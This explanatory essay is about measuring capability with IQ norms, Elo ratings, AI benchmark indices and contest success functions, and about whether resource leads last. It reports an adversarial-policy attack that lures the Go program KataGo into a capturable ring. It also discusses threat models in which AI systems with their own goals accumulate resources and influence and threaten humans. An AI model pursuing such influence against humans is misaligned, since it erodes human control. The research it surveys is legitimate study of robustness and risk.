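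Whether the model fits is a separate matter, and it is hard to check directly with people because Ann will remember the question the second time. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that testers can put the same question to a language model many times and get independent answers, which lets them estimate each probability and test the pattern. The pattern breaks if one language model is better at mathematics and another at programming. A question can also become easier for reasons unrelated to ability, such as the answer appearing in a language model's training data.

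### What IQ scores and chess results conceal

IQ scores are relative by design. Test makers reset the average of a reference sample to 100 for each new edition, so a gain that everybody shares no longer shows up in the average.

The political scientist James Flynn measured the hidden gain by comparing how the same people scored on old and new editions of IQ tests. They tended to score higher against the old norms, which served as the frozen opponent. In 1984 he estimated that Americans had gained nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about 3 points a decade. An American who scored an average 100 by the 1978 norms would have scored about 114 by the 1932 norms.

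This rise, now called the Flynn effect, is an absolute change in test performance, which is narrower than intelligence. The gains were large on abstract pattern puzzles and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic, so the size of the overall gain depends on the mix of questions. The rise did not continue everywhere. In Norway, military conscripts' scores rose for men born up to about the mid-1970s and then fell for those born later. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg reported in 2018 that both the rise and the fall also appeared among brothers in the same families. This suggests that the causes are schooling or other surroundings, rather than which families have more children. Resetting the average score to 100 every generation would have hidden both the rise and the decline.

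Although chess has no old norms, records of old games survive. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth judged players by the quality of their moves instead of their results. They used a chess engine much stronger than any human to evaluate the available moves in each position. They described each player with two numbers, one for how well the player notices small differences in value between moves and one for how reliably the player avoids large mistakes. By fitting these numbers to games by people at each rating level, they could convert move quality into an Elo rating.

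When Regan and Haworth compared games from different decades, players with the same rating turned out to have played about equally well. They concluded that there had been little or no rating inflation. Nothing in the Elo formula guaranteed this, and it took an outside standard to find it out. (The engine isn't a perfect standard. A move that sets a nasty trap may look poor to a program that sees through it and still be a good choice against a tired human.)

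### A ladder that stays where it is

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, make the same distinction in a proposed test of general intelligence. The test samples many games and, like Legg and Hutter's measure, gives simpler ones more weight. They define an absolute measure for single-agent games and a relative one for multi-agent games, which can produce an Elo-style ranking. They think the relative measure may describe an agent more richly but is less objective.

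The same game can belong to either group. Chess against the other entrants gives a relative score, while chess against a fixed copy of Deep Blue counts as a single-agent game, because the opponent is part of the environment. Schaul and colleagues add the length of the opponent's program and its computing time to the complexity of the game. Every ten extra bits of complexity divide a game's weight by 1,024, so, oddly, a win against a sophisticated opponent adds far less to the score than a win against a crude one. Schaul and colleagues defend such weights by arguing that complex games far outnumber simple ones, so the complex games together still count for a good deal.

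In 2011 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a measure that gives credit for the hardest opponents instead. In each round, a predictor and an evader each choose 0 or 1. The predictor wins if the choices match, and the evader wins if they differ. An evader that always plays 1 is easy to beat. One that repeats 0, 0, 1 takes a little longer to work out, and one that plays 1 only in prime-numbered rounds requires a predictor that can recognise primes. The predictor beats an evader if it wins every round from some point onward.

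Hibbard sorts the evaders into numbered classes, each larger than the last, by how much computing time they may use. A predictor's intelligence is the number of the highest class in which it beats every evader. Although each evader plays to win, the score is absolute, because the classes stay the same when other predictors improve. No predictor can beat every evader, because for any predictor, some evader runs a copy of it and plays the opposite. The exact scores depend on how one sorts the computing times, a choice Hibbard and Samuel Alexander later called somewhat arbitrary.

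The blog post *more on predicting agents* suggests that one agent's intelligence relative to another might be its ability to predict the other. For example, if an agent's behaviour follows a polynomial, a predictor that can handle polynomials of higher degree can in principle predict it perfectly, while one limited to lower degrees will often be wrong. A commenter objects that on this view nothing is smarter than a true random number generator, which is obviously not intelligent. Hibbard's ladder avoids the objection because its evaders are programs that follow definite rules, and only the predictor gets a score.

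### Building a ladder out of benchmarks

AI researchers need ladders because their tests wear out. A benchmark (a standard set of problems for comparing models) may be too hard for every model one year and too easy to separate them soon afterward. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many benchmarks into one scale, and the research organisation Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula is Rasch's with one addition:

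expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each benchmark's slope is how quickly its scores climb as capability rises. Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Even if two models were tested on different benchmarks, they can be compared through other models tested on both.

As with Elo, adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a fairly easy test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. The formula then gives expected scores of about 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On an imaginary harder benchmark with a difficulty of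 2.65 and a slope of 4, they would score about 1.5% and 50%. The same gain in capability therefore adds about 10 percentage points on WinoGrande and nearly 50 on the harder benchmark.

Ho and colleagues found that the best models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year. The top ten models at the time were all within about 0.2 units of one another, so a year of progress was more than twice the gap between first place and tenth. A league table of those ten models would have shown the small gaps between them but not the general rise.

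The published index uses a different scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water set the Celsius scale. Epoch AI describes an index value on its own as "an abstract number" and provides curves that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues also tried converting capability into the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, which is some evidence that the scale measures more than skill at benchmarks.

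Anchoring still leaves choices to the people who build the index. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, although the questions are the same. Ho and colleagues point this out, along with a probable bias in their collection toward mathematics and reasoning. They also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them.

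A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, an image-understanding test on which several Gemini models beat their predicted scores. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the one number with four, for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, acting as an agent, and older question-and-answer tests. In its results, AI models have passed every group of humans on scientific knowledge and reasoning, while human experts still lead on fluid intelligence. To say whether the models are above or below human experts overall, one would again have to choose weights.

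### When every rating is equal and every match is decided

Suppose three programs play a game like rock-paper-scissors. A beats B in 99% of games, B beats C in 99%, and C beats A in 99%. Each program wins half its games overall, so all three have the same Elo rating. The Elo formula therefore predicts an even match for every pair, which is badly wrong, and collecting more results won't correct the error.

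Now let a second copy of C join, and suppose the two copies split their games evenly.

| | Average score with three players | Average score after a second C joins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 |

B has risen because it now has two opponents that it nearly always beats, while A has two that nearly always beat it. Fitting Elo ratings to the new results puts B about 180 points above A, which predicts that B will take about 74% of the points when they meet, but B takes 1%. Balduzzi and colleagues use this example to show that copies of a weak opponent can inflate a rating.

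Balduzzi and colleagues found a milder cycle among real Go programs. One version of DeepMind's AlphaGo beat another in 70% of games. The second version won all its games against the program Zen, but Zen won 60% of its games against the first. The favourites predicted from Elo ratings were wrong in two of the three pairings. When the researchers gave each program two more numbers describing which opponents it tends to beat, the predicted favourites were correct in all three.

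"Re-evaluating Evaluation" proposes Nash averaging to deal with copies. The method uses a game in which two people each choose a program, or a lottery over several programs, knowing that the other is doing the same. In the three-program example, the only lottery that nobody can beat on average gives each program a one-third chance. When a second copy of C is added, the two copies share C's third. Rating each program by its results against this lottery gives them all the same rating, as it should.

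The method also works with tasks in place of opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents, including a human, on 54 Atari video games. The human tied for first place with the best programs, contrary to well-known claims that programs played better than humans. The researchers suggest that those claims arose partly because the collection of games happened to suit the programs.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) argues that ignoring copies of tasks is too strict a requirement, because it leaves no way to give an important task more weight. We can't tell from the results alone whether a test includes ten similar tasks because of an accident in how it was assembled or because people do that kind of work ten times as often.

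### Who else is on the leaderboard?

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, shows users two answers to the same request and asks which they prefer. It treats each preference as a win and estimates ratings from the wins. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that if a single number per model described users' preferences exactly, a model's strength could be estimated from any schedule of opponents, apart from random error. But if users prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a company can change its rivals' ratings by entering several near-copies of one model. Near-copies of C, for example, would raise B's rating and lower A's.

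Entering many models can also raise a company's published score by luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4, and that some companies could choose to publish only their best result. Suppose all 27 variants were equally good and each measured rating had a typical random error of 10 points. On average, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high, an advantage that a competitor with only one entry wouldn't get.

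Singh and colleagues also criticised the removal of older models from the comparisons. If users' requests change over time, a model removed last year and one added this year have been tested on different requests, and fewer shared opponents remain to connect their scores. Keeping some old models in the comparisons would help, for the same reason that the frozen program F helped with A and B.

### Strong programs that lose to weak ones

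How much this matters depends on how common cycles are. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes picturing the strategies in a game as a spinning top. Height represents skill, and better strategies usually beat worse ones. The width at each height represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play almost perfectly and few ways to lose to nearly everyone. In between there are many styles, each with its own strengths and weaknesses.

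They prove that the middle can contain a very large number of strategies. Two players can use their early moves to signal which strategy each is following, and then one of them can lose on purpose, following a list agreed in advance. This makes any pattern of wins and losses possible, including a cycle, as long as the players have enough moves to signal their strategies before the result is settled. Noughts and crosses has room for 47 such strategies, and Go has room for at least 2^1000. The proof shows that huge cycles exist, but nobody would play like this in earnest, so it doesn't show that players encounter them.

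The evidence for the shape as a whole is empirical. Czarnecki and colleagues report it in nine games, and *JiangJun* (2023) reports it in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where cycles were most common at middle ratings and rarer among weaker and stronger players. If this holds generally, a single rating should work best among the strongest players.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves, but Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, so it learned only what worked against that opponent. The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against a version that plays better than any human.

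Amateurs beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo, which beats professional Go players. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and leaving it open to capture. Letting KataGo search much longer didn't remove the weakness, since the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Human experts learned to use the same trick.

Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the idea that play becomes steadily more transitive as skill rises. It may also mean that KataGo was further from the tip of the spinning top than its record suggested. In the simplest version of the picture, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so all the members of a cycle must be in the same layer. KataGo would then be in the same layer as a program that loses to amateurs. Its rating against humans correctly described its results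 against opponents who hadn't found the trick.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with the dangerous rings to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the retrained program defended well against the original adversary but not against new ones. One new adversary tricked it into giving away two stones when the rules stopped it from recapturing, and won 91% of games at a moderate search setting. Another used a larger ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched heavily.

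Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for an attack and the defender trained against it. With a modest amount of search, the final defender won nearly every game against each adversary it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games against it. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer didn't prevent the ring attack either. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed the attacks on KataGo among the known imperfections of programs trained this way.

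## Does steady growth in resources keep a lead?

An Elo gap predicts results, but a tournament team buys computing power. To work out what happens to the team that adds 10 MIPS a year while its rival adds 20, we need a returns curve for chess that converts computing power into Elo.

### What a doubling buys

In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, tested how much searching deeper improved its play by matching it against copies of itself that looked one half-move further ahead. When Belle searched three half-moves deep, it scored only 4 points out of 20 against the copy that searched four. Thompson estimated the gain at about 100 Elo points per doubling of speed, and somewhat less once Belle's rating passed 2000. *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (Grace 2015), an article for the research project AI Impacts, gives a lower figure of 30 to 60 points per doubling.

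The figures differ partly because they start from different amounts of search, and doubling adds less as search grows. When the engine Houdini 3 played copies of itself, going from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 points, while going from 2 million to 4 million added 79. Stockfish 8 gained only about 14 points from twice the thinking time on a modern computer, though that test had only 100 games, too few to give a precise figure. Matches between copies may also exaggerate the gain from extra speed against other programs. In a computer-chess forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass (2026) claims that the best engines now gain almost nothing from doubled speed, but he gives no measurements.

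The cleanest curve comes from Hex, a simpler game in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks learned by playing against themselves, using the AlphaZero method. A program called MoHex already plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so Jones could set perfect play at zero and rate weaker players below it.

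With very little computing power for training, the networks play no better than chance. Their ratings then rise by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, or about 150 per doubling, until they level off at perfect play. Each time the board grows by one row and column, perfect play takes about seven times as much computing power, but ratings rise at the same rate on every board. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros later found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

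On the climbing part of the curve, a Hex program with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two thirds of the games. Jones points out that a simple lottery gives the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of computing power, and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two times in three. Perhaps a Hex program has a pool of strategies that grows with its computing power, and the program that finds the better strategy wins. Jones treats the match as a coincidence until someone sees it in other games. Chess doesn't show it at Grace's figures, since 60 Elo points per doubling gives the side with twice the computing power an expected score of only 59%.

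A returns curve also depends on the way of playing, not just on the game. Grace very roughly estimates that human brains gain about 300 Elo points per doubling in size. She combines a correlation of about one third between brain size and intelligence with another writer's guess at how much intelligence improves chess play. She calls each of these steps problematic, and we can't infer what a brain twice the size would do from a correlation between people's brain sizes and their test scores.

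### The tournament, year by year

If both teams start with 100 MIPS, then after ten years the slower team has 200 and the faster one 300, an advantage of 1.5 times, or about 0.585 of a doubling. If every doubling of computing power adds 60 Elo points, the top of Grace's range, that advantage is worth 35 points and lowers the slower team's expected score from 50% to 45%.

The slower team's expected score doesn't fall much further. After a century the teams have 1,100 and 2,100 MIPS, and the ratio between them approaches 2 but never reaches it. A ratio of 2 is worth 60 points, so the slower team's expected score approaches 41%. Its results against this rival do get worse, but it never comes close to losing every game, even when the rival is thousands of MIPS ahead. The slower team therefore gains something from its extra machines, contrary to what we supposed in the first section.

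Other patterns of growth give different results.

| The two teams | Whose score | At the start | After 10 years | After 30 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start at 100 MIPS; one adds 10 a year, the other 20 | The slower team | 50% | 45% | 43% | 41% |
| One starts at 200, the other at 100; both add 10 a year | The leader | 59% | 55% | 53% | 50% |
| One starts at 200, the other at 100; both double every two years | The leader | 59% | 59% | 59% | 59% |
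| Both start at 100; one doubles every two years, the other every three | The faster team | 50% | 64% | 85% | 100% |

In the second row, the leader always stays exactly 100 MIPS ahead, but its lead in results gradually disappears. In the last row, the faster team has completed six doublings after twelve years and its rival four. That two-doubling lead gives it a 120-point advantage, or an expected score of 67%. After thirty years, the lead is five doublings.

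The general rule is that when returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling adds the same number of points, only the ratio of resources matters:

Elo gap = 60 × log₂(A's resources / B's resources)

Adding a fixed amount each year makes the ratio settle down, and equal percentage growth keeps it where it is. Only a team with a faster *rate* of growth keeps pulling away. Putting the gap into the Elo formula gives a handy approximation:

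A's expected score ≈ √A / (√A + √B)

where A and B now stand for the two teams' resources. With 200 and 300 MIPS, the square roots are about 14.1 and 17.3, and 14.1 divided by 31.4 is 45%, as before.

People often say this kind of curve shows diminishing returns, and per MIPS it does, because going from 100 to 200 MIPS adds as many rating points as going from 10,000 to 20,000. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, uses chess ratings as an example of sharply diminishing returns to computing power. But computing power doubled repeatedly for decades, and a team whose resources double on schedule gains the same number of points in every period.

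The slower team improves under every one of these patterns when its opponent is never upgraded. Suppose it plays a copy of its own machine frozen at 100 MIPS. After ten years its resources have doubled once, and its expected score is 59% of the points. The expected score rises to 67% after thirty years, with the second doubling, and to about 74% after seventy years, with the third. It keeps rising towards 100%, although each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

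Better software can change all these figures. If a programmer finds a way to play as well with half the computing power, the team gains the equivalent of a doubling, which is the most the slower team in the first row can ever fall behind. The gain lasts only until the rival learns the same method. Chess programmers have made many gains of this size. Tests with slowed-down hardware suggest that Stockfish 8, released in 2016, could have played at about Kasparov's level on a home computer from the mid-1990s, while IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him in 1997.

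### When perfect play is a draw

The rule about ratios holds only where the curve climbs steadily. With twice its opponent's search, Houdini 3 had an expected score of 85% at the low end of the curve but only 61% at the high end. So if two teams both double their machines, the richer team's advantage shrinks even though the ratio between them stays the same.

A likely reason is that perfect play by both sides in chess leads to a draw. Nobody has proved this, but strong players have long believed it. Chess History's *Chess Draws* quotes Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, who wrote in 1889 that all experts conceded it. Yet The Spectator (2022) notes that 75% of the games in his 1886 title match had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's world championship matches. It attributes the change to the greater skill of modern players, who make far fewer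 mistakes.

Correspondence chess takes this further, because players have days for each move and may consult engines. According to results compiled by CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, 25.9% of the games in the first world championship final, which began in 1950, were draws. The share was 54.4% in the 16th final (begun in 1999) and 93.4% in the 30th (begun in 2017). It was 87.5% in the 32nd, but one player lost 13 of his 16 games, and only 4 of the 120 games among the other sixteen players had a winner. Jon Edwards, who won that final, uses one of his games in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* to show how hard it has become to win at the top.

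The next final had no ordinary wins. The International Correspondence Chess Federation's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists 126 draws and 10 wins, all ten because a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event. The ten players who won their games against him shared the title, and the six who drew with him finished half a point behind, so his death decided the championship. In the following year's report, Tani (2026) wrote that 54% of the games in the 34th final had ended by August 2026, all of them in draws.

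At this level, extra resources do almost nothing to improve a player's results against an equally careful opponent, though she could still beat an amateur nearly every time. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the share of draws at around 98% in many correspondence tournaments. Even if the player with the better computer won all the remaining games, she would score 51%, an Elo gap of about 7 points.

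A ceiling like this favours whoever is behind. Suppose that perfect play took 1,000 MIPS and both teams started from 100. The team that adds 20 a year would get there after 45 years and the other team after 90. From then on they would draw every game, however much more computing power either of them bought. The lead would also disappear in Hex, which always has a winner, because Jones had each pair of programs play twice with the colours swapped, and two perfect players would win one game each.

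Organisers who want a winner have to change the contest. The Top Chess Engine Championship starts its games from positions that give one side an edge. Nickel describes a scoring system invented by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. A win scores 5–0, and a draw scores 3–1 if one player has more material left on the board or 2–2 if neither does. A correspondence tournament with thirteen players began testing the system in November 2025. If it works, the results will again reflect differences in capability that the old scoring hid, without any player having improved.

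### When capability buys resources

So far, the teams' budgets have come from outside. In business, war and research, an agent can use what it has to get more, and whether a lead lasts depends on how strongly it can do so. Suppose a leader has 200 MIPS and a follower has 100, and the amount each adds every year depends on what it already has.

| Growth each year | Leader after five years | Follower after five years | Ratio | Leader's expected score |
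|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MIPS, whatever the team has | 250 | 150 | 1.7 | 56% |
| 10% of what the team has | 322 | 161 | 2.0 | 59% |
| 10% for a team with 100 MIPS, 20% for one with 200, and so on in proportion | 822 | 180 | 4.6 | 68% |

The follower grows in every row, but it gains on the leader only in the first. It keeps its place in the second and falls further behind in the third.

The dispute over which row best describes intelligence goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much further improvement each improvement leads to, and borrows the letter *k* from nuclear physics to distinguish three cases. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons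 that each neutron produces. If *k* is 0.5, one neutron leads on average to a half, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on, and the total never exceeds 2. At 0.9 the total approaches 10. Above 1 the total keeps growing until something stops the reaction.

If *k* is well below 1, self-improvement soon levels off. The argument for this case is that most interesting problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so an amount of work *w* improves a system by only about log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000, the first round yields a gain of 6.908, the natural logarithm of 1,000. Adding that gain to 1,000 and taking the logarithm again yields 6.915, and repeating the step changes the result by less than 0.00001.

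Returns in chess and Hex are roughly logarithmic, which seems to support this case, but the measurements don't cover how much money a team earns from extra Elo points. If each 60-point gain doubled a team's prize money, and the team spent all of it on hardware, every doubling of the machine would pay for the next one. The team's hardware would then grow exponentially despite the logarithmic returns. The log(*w*) argument leaves out these earnings by treating the gain in capability as if it were itself the new resource.

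In the middle case, *k* is just above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while clever people reinvested their discoveries, and on this view clever machines would continue the pattern, perhaps faster. No single AI would matter much beside an economy of more than seven billion people, so the economy as a whole would drive most progress in AI. Yudkowsky attributes this view to the economist Robin Hanson but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. In a 2008 public debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that progress comes mostly from many small innovations, which competitors can buy or copy, so one project is unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else combined.

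Yudkowsky himself defends the third case, with *k* well above 1. Humans have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in almost everything except their own brains, whose size and speed they couldn't change. An AI could spend its gains on a larger and faster mind. He adds that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which it should have if each step in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last. (He calls this comparison incredibly oversimplified.)

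How quickly the returns arrive matters as much as their size. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 counting only the neutrons released immediately, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

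A lead of a fixed length of time is worth more when resources grow faster. Suppose a follower does exactly what the leader does, six months later. If resources double every two years, the leader has about 1.2 times the follower's resources and, at 60 rating points per doubling, an expected score of 52%. If they double every month, the leader has 64 times the follower's resources and an expected score of 89%. In the 1990s, Hanson forecast that machine intelligence would make the economy double in anywhere from a month to a year. At that rate, even a short delay would be a serious disadvantage for anyone who couldn't share in the growth. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether gains would spread faster than they compound.

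In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect that a lead in resources would at least not grow by itself. He called it the strategy-stealing assumption, after a proof that the first player in the board game Hex has a winning strategy. Suppose the second player had one instead. The first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy as if playing second, since an extra stone never hurts in Hex. Both players would then win, which is impossible. Hex can't be drawn, so the first player must have a winning strategy, although the proof doesn't show what it is.

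Christiano applied the idea to the whole economy. Suppose that AI systems with their own goals control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. A group of humans who also control 1% could follow a plan similar to any plan the AI systems have for turning their share into influence over the future. Humans should then be able to keep about 99% of the influence in the long run. If the assumption holds, every party's resources can grow at the same rate, as in the second row of the table above.

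Christiano listed many ways for it to fail, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has explored the problem by asking whether good values can survive competition. Some goals make it easier to compete than others. An agent that wants only to expand can reinvest everything, while people also want to live well in the meantime and won't copy a plan they consider wrong. People need air, food and a tolerable climate, so a rival that doesn't need them can make threats that people can't make in return. And people can't use a plan that relies on very capable AI unless they can get such systems to pursue human goals.

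The Hex proof avoids all of this because both players want the same kind of thing and see the same board. It also assumes that having more never hurts, but it doesn't cover plans that work only on a large scale. If the best available factory costs more than a small team owns, that team cannot follow the leader's plan even if it knows every detail. The larger team would then be in the third row of the table, while the smaller one could not leave the second.

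### How long AI companies stay ahead

AI developers compete and reinvest, so how often the top-ranked model changes gives some evidence of how long leads last. Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from about 126 points for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 held first place for about a year, and no model since has held it for much more than three months.

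The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a news article on these figures, reports that the leading model changed 17 times from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Both figures are for models rather than companies, and a company can keep the lead when the top model changes, as OpenAI did when GPT-5 replaced o3-pro.

In 8 of the 17 changes in Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, a company replaced its own model. The lead passed from one company to another nine times between February 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI held it for nearly four fifths of that period, including three stretches of six to seven months. Anthropic and Google together took the lead from OpenAI five times. On the four occasions before June 2026, OpenAI regained it within three months, and once within sixteen days.

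Some of the nine changes may not have been real. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points, and Claude Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8, while the uncertainty on each score was several points. The index also covers only models that somebody has tested, so it can't show whether a company had a stronger model it hadn't released.

A lead looks even more durable when the contestants are countries. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. By comparison, over the same three years a model's lead usually lasted weeks and a company's often lasted months.

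These delays also show roughly how fast gains spread. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. This supports Hanson's view that competitors soon catch up with any particular advance, and it means that someone with a fixed problem can usually wait a few months for a free model that solves it. It doesn't settle his dispute with Yudkowsky, because if capabilities started doubling every few weeks, a four-month delay would be a far larger gap than it is at the present pace.

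## If both sides improve equally, does the balance stay the same?

When both chess teams doubled their computing power, their chances against each other stayed the same, but when both added 100 MIPS, the weaker team caught up a little. The teams improved equally in both cases, first by the same factor and then by the same amount. Which kind of equal improvement preserves the balance depends on how strength affects the chances of winning in a given contest.

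### Doubling both sides, or adding the same to both

Economists call a rule of this kind a contest success function. Gordon Tullock used one to study rivals who spend money to win a privilege from the government. If their strengths are a and b, the first rival's chance of winning is

a^m / (a^m + b^m)

where m is a positive number that depends on the contest. If m is 1, a company that spends $2 million on lobbying against a rival's $1 million has a two-thirds chance. Only the ratio of the two strengths matters.

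Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that economists had overlooked a second family of formulas, in which only the difference matters:

1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − b)))

Here e is about 2.718, and k sets how much each unit of difference counts. With m and k both equal to 1, strengths of 2 and 1 give the stronger side these chances:

| Strengths | Ratio form | Difference form |
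|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 73% |
| 4 and 2 (both doubled) | 67% | 88% |
| 4 and 3 (both gained 2) | 57% | 73% |

If both sides double their strength, the balance stays the same in the ratio form but shifts toward the stronger side in the difference form. If both sides instead gain the same amount, the balance shifts toward the weaker side in the ratio form and stays the same in the difference form.

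Hirshleifer had a wide range of contests in mind, including wars, election campaigns, strikes, lawsuits and rivalry between siblings. He thought the ratio form suited armies on a uniform battlefield that have full information and weapons that never lose their effect. The difference form fits better when the losing side has somewhere to hide, information is poor, or the winner gets tired or distracted. Under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything, however little its rival commits, but under the difference form with k = 1, a side with strength 0 still gets 27% against a rival with strength 1. Hirshleifer uses this to explain why a country might surrender even to an enemy it can't appease. Finding and carrying off everything of value takes the victor a lot of effort, so the loser can expect to keep something.

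The choice of formula also affects whether rivals can stop spending. Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 100, and each unit of strength costs 1. If both spend nothing, they share the prize. Under the ratio form, either could take all of it by spending a penny, so they won't both keep spending nothing. If m is 1, each ends up spending 25. Their chances are still even, but together they have spent half the value of the prize. Under the difference form with k = 0.04, an extra unit of strength never earns more than it costs, so both can safely spend nothing.

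### What the exponent measures

A chess match at 60 Elo points per doubling is a ratio contest in computing power. If one team has r times as much as the other, the gap is 60 × log₂(r) points, and the Elo formula becomes

expected score = r^m / (r^m + 1), where m = 60 × log₂(10) / 400 ≈ 0.5

The approximation for the tournament contained square roots because its exponent was one half. At 120 points per doubling, m would be about 1. The random-number lottery that matched the results in Hex is Tullock's formula with m exactly 1.

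Measured in rating points, however, the match is a difference contest, because the Elo formula uses only the gap between the two ratings. The same match can be both kinds of contest because ratings rise with the logarithm of computing power, which means that a given difference in ratings corresponds to a given ratio of computing power. So to predict what "equal improvement" will do to a match, we have to know whether the teams gained equal numbers of rating points, equal percentages of computing power or equal numbers of MIPS.

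The exponent m determines how strongly a contest favours the side with more resources. A side with twice its rival's resources wins 59% of the time if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1, 89% if m is 3 and 99.9% if m is 10. The contest becomes a coin toss as m approaches zero, while in the limit of very large m the side with more resources always wins, as in an auction where the highest bidder takes the prize. Hirshleifer notes that Frederick Lanchester's equations for military combat describe this second extreme.

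If m is above 1, a side that is far behind gets increasing returns at first, so each extra unit of strength improves its chances by more than the last one did. If m is 3, this continues until it has about 79% of its rival's strength.

The exponent in a contest of resources combines the returns curve, which turns resources into capability, with the luck that remains once capability is known. A low exponent reflects luck in a lottery, but chess has no dice, and its exponent is low because doubling a machine's computing power improves its play only modestly. Separating out the luck would require comparing capabilities directly, for example by counting how often a player who chooses better moves still loses.

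### When one side attacks and the other defends

Both formulas treat the two sides as interchangeable, so equal strengths always give even chances. This makes sense for two chess teams or two lobbyists, but much less for an army guarding a border and one trying to cross it.

Military strategists have often described the balance between offence and defence with a single ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. This implies that the attacker would need $6 million to beat a $2 million defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance often changes as both sides invest more. In their models, extra investment on both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

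Equal gains can favour the defender. A wall along half a border is of little use, because attackers can go round the end. Doubling its length closes the border and makes the wall far more than twice as useful to the defender. The Maginot Line, a string of French fortifications, did not cover the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited this gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

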